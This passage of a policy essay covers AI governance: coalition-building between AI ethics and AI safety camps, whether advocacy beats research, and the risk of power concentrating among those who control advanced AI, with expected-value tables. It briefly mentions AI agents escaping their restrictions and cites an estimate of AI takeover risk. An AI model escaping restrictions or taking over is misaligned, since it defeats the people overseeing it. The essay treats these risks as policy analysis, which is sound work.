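People focused on AI's present harms might worry about surveillance, while those focused on its long-term risks might worry about a government using AI to make its values permanent. Both groups could support a law requiring officials to disclose how such systems work. Stix and Maas think a united community would have more influence, because policymakers may treat quarrelling experts as just another set of interest groups.

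Stix and Maas also identify several weaknesses. An agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has settled what it covers. Suppose both camps support a duty to report AI incidents, but the regulator can fund only 50 investigations. One camp may want to use them on wrongful arrests and the other on agents that escape their restrictions. Agreeing too early can also end a discussion that would have led both camps to a better policy. And if the agreement consists only of vague principles, such as a promise of "responsible AI" rather than a list of required safety tests, it hides the dispute without producing any action.

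Cooperation of this kind is most useful if good policies already exist and lack only support. The head of a think tank argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that governments and companies are failing to apply measures experts have recommended for years, such as screening synthetic DNA orders to stop someone from making a pathogen. He therefore thinks another hour spent talking to policymakers is worth more than another hour of research. He acknowledges that his organisation does this sort of work, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

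His evidence that policymakers seldom hear about catastrophic risks is fairly strong. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 32 discussed biological risks and one mentioned "takeover". A submission could discuss loss of control in other words, so the last figure may be too low. He also cites a count of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023. Of the 97 meetings, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

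His claim that usable policies exist also has support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts considered many of them effective and technically feasible, especially incident reporting, risk assessments before release, and outside audits before release. Some of these measures have since become law, so the political obstacles can be overcome.

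It is less clear that more advocacy would remove those obstacles. He cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, though Greenblatt later reduced his estimate of the effect. Even if the original figures were right, they would measure the benefit of an agreement, not how much a campaign would raise the chance of getting one. He also notes that even long doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, change attitudes only slightly. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, but the same evidence could mean that political will takes a lot of work to create. The argument also applies only to risks for which somebody has a workable policy, and power centralisation may not be one of them.

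### The case of power centralisation

Power centralisation is the concentration of wealth and control among people with access to powerful AI. The experts in the Delphi study rated it among the most severe risks, yet only 21 of the 684 federal documents mention it. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that power is already unequal but still fairly widely distributed, and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. In *New 80k problem profile*, she explains that automation could change this by making human labour less valuable, letting a small group direct a huge AI workforce, and perhaps giving one developer a great advantage over everyone else.

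A government could lose power to people who control advanced AI without any public warning, because a company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a small group with such a model might organise a coup that would once have required many human conspirators. A government could also lose power gradually, without any plot, if it came to depend on one company's systems for essential operations.

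AI is difficult to regulate because the people who would have to write or obey the rules may benefit from breaking them. The Delphi experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility for almost every AI risk, but one of them pointed out that the companies building AI are often in the best position to profit from it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that centralised systems under executive authorities, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. When several organisations ran a system, each could leave responsibility to the others.

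Capability thresholds don't solve this problem, because testing what a model can do doesn't show who controls it. A regulator would need other measurements, such as how many employees can give the most capable model a new task without anyone else's approval, or how long a ministry could operate if one supplier switched off its systems.

Even so, the experts estimated that practical safeguards would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 18% to 11%, a drop of about 39%. For weapons and cyberattacks, the chance would fall from 21% to 12%, or about 43%. But the experts were asked to assume that governments and companies would make the effort, which may be the least realistic part of the estimate for power centralisation.

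Suppose a government can afford only one programme, and a programme on weapons has a 50% chance of getting its safeguards into force. If those safeguards would lower the chance of a catastrophe by nine percentage points, the programme would lower it by an average of 4.5 points. The value of a programme on power centralisation also depends on its chance of success.

| Chance that the safeguards come into force | Average reduction in the chance of a power-related catastrophe | Better choice if the catastrophes are equally bad |
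|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | Weapons |
| 50% | 3.5 points | Weapons |
| 80% | 5.6 points | Power centralisation |

If both catastrophes would be equally bad, the government should choose to work on power centralisation only if its chance of success is above about 64%. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If a power-related catastrophe would be ten times as bad, a 6.4% chance of success would be enough. Someone who thinks the problem is nearly intractable could therefore still give it priority if they also think its worst outcome would be exceptionally bad and hard to reverse.

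A government that can't decide between these assumptions could start with cheap measures. Stix and Maas suggest adapting existing rules as "second-best tools" when new ones would take too long. Under the EU's code, companies already have to tell the AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. Officials could use these reports to look for dangerous concentrations of control. However, the reports are due before a company puts a model on the market, so a company might never have to report a model that it keeps for itself.

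Starting early matters more for this risk than for most, because it may become harder to address as it grows. A legislature can require a company to share control of its systems while the government can still manage without them. Once ministries, banks and the army depend on those systems, the company could threaten to withdraw them, and legislators might drop the proposal before it came to a vote.
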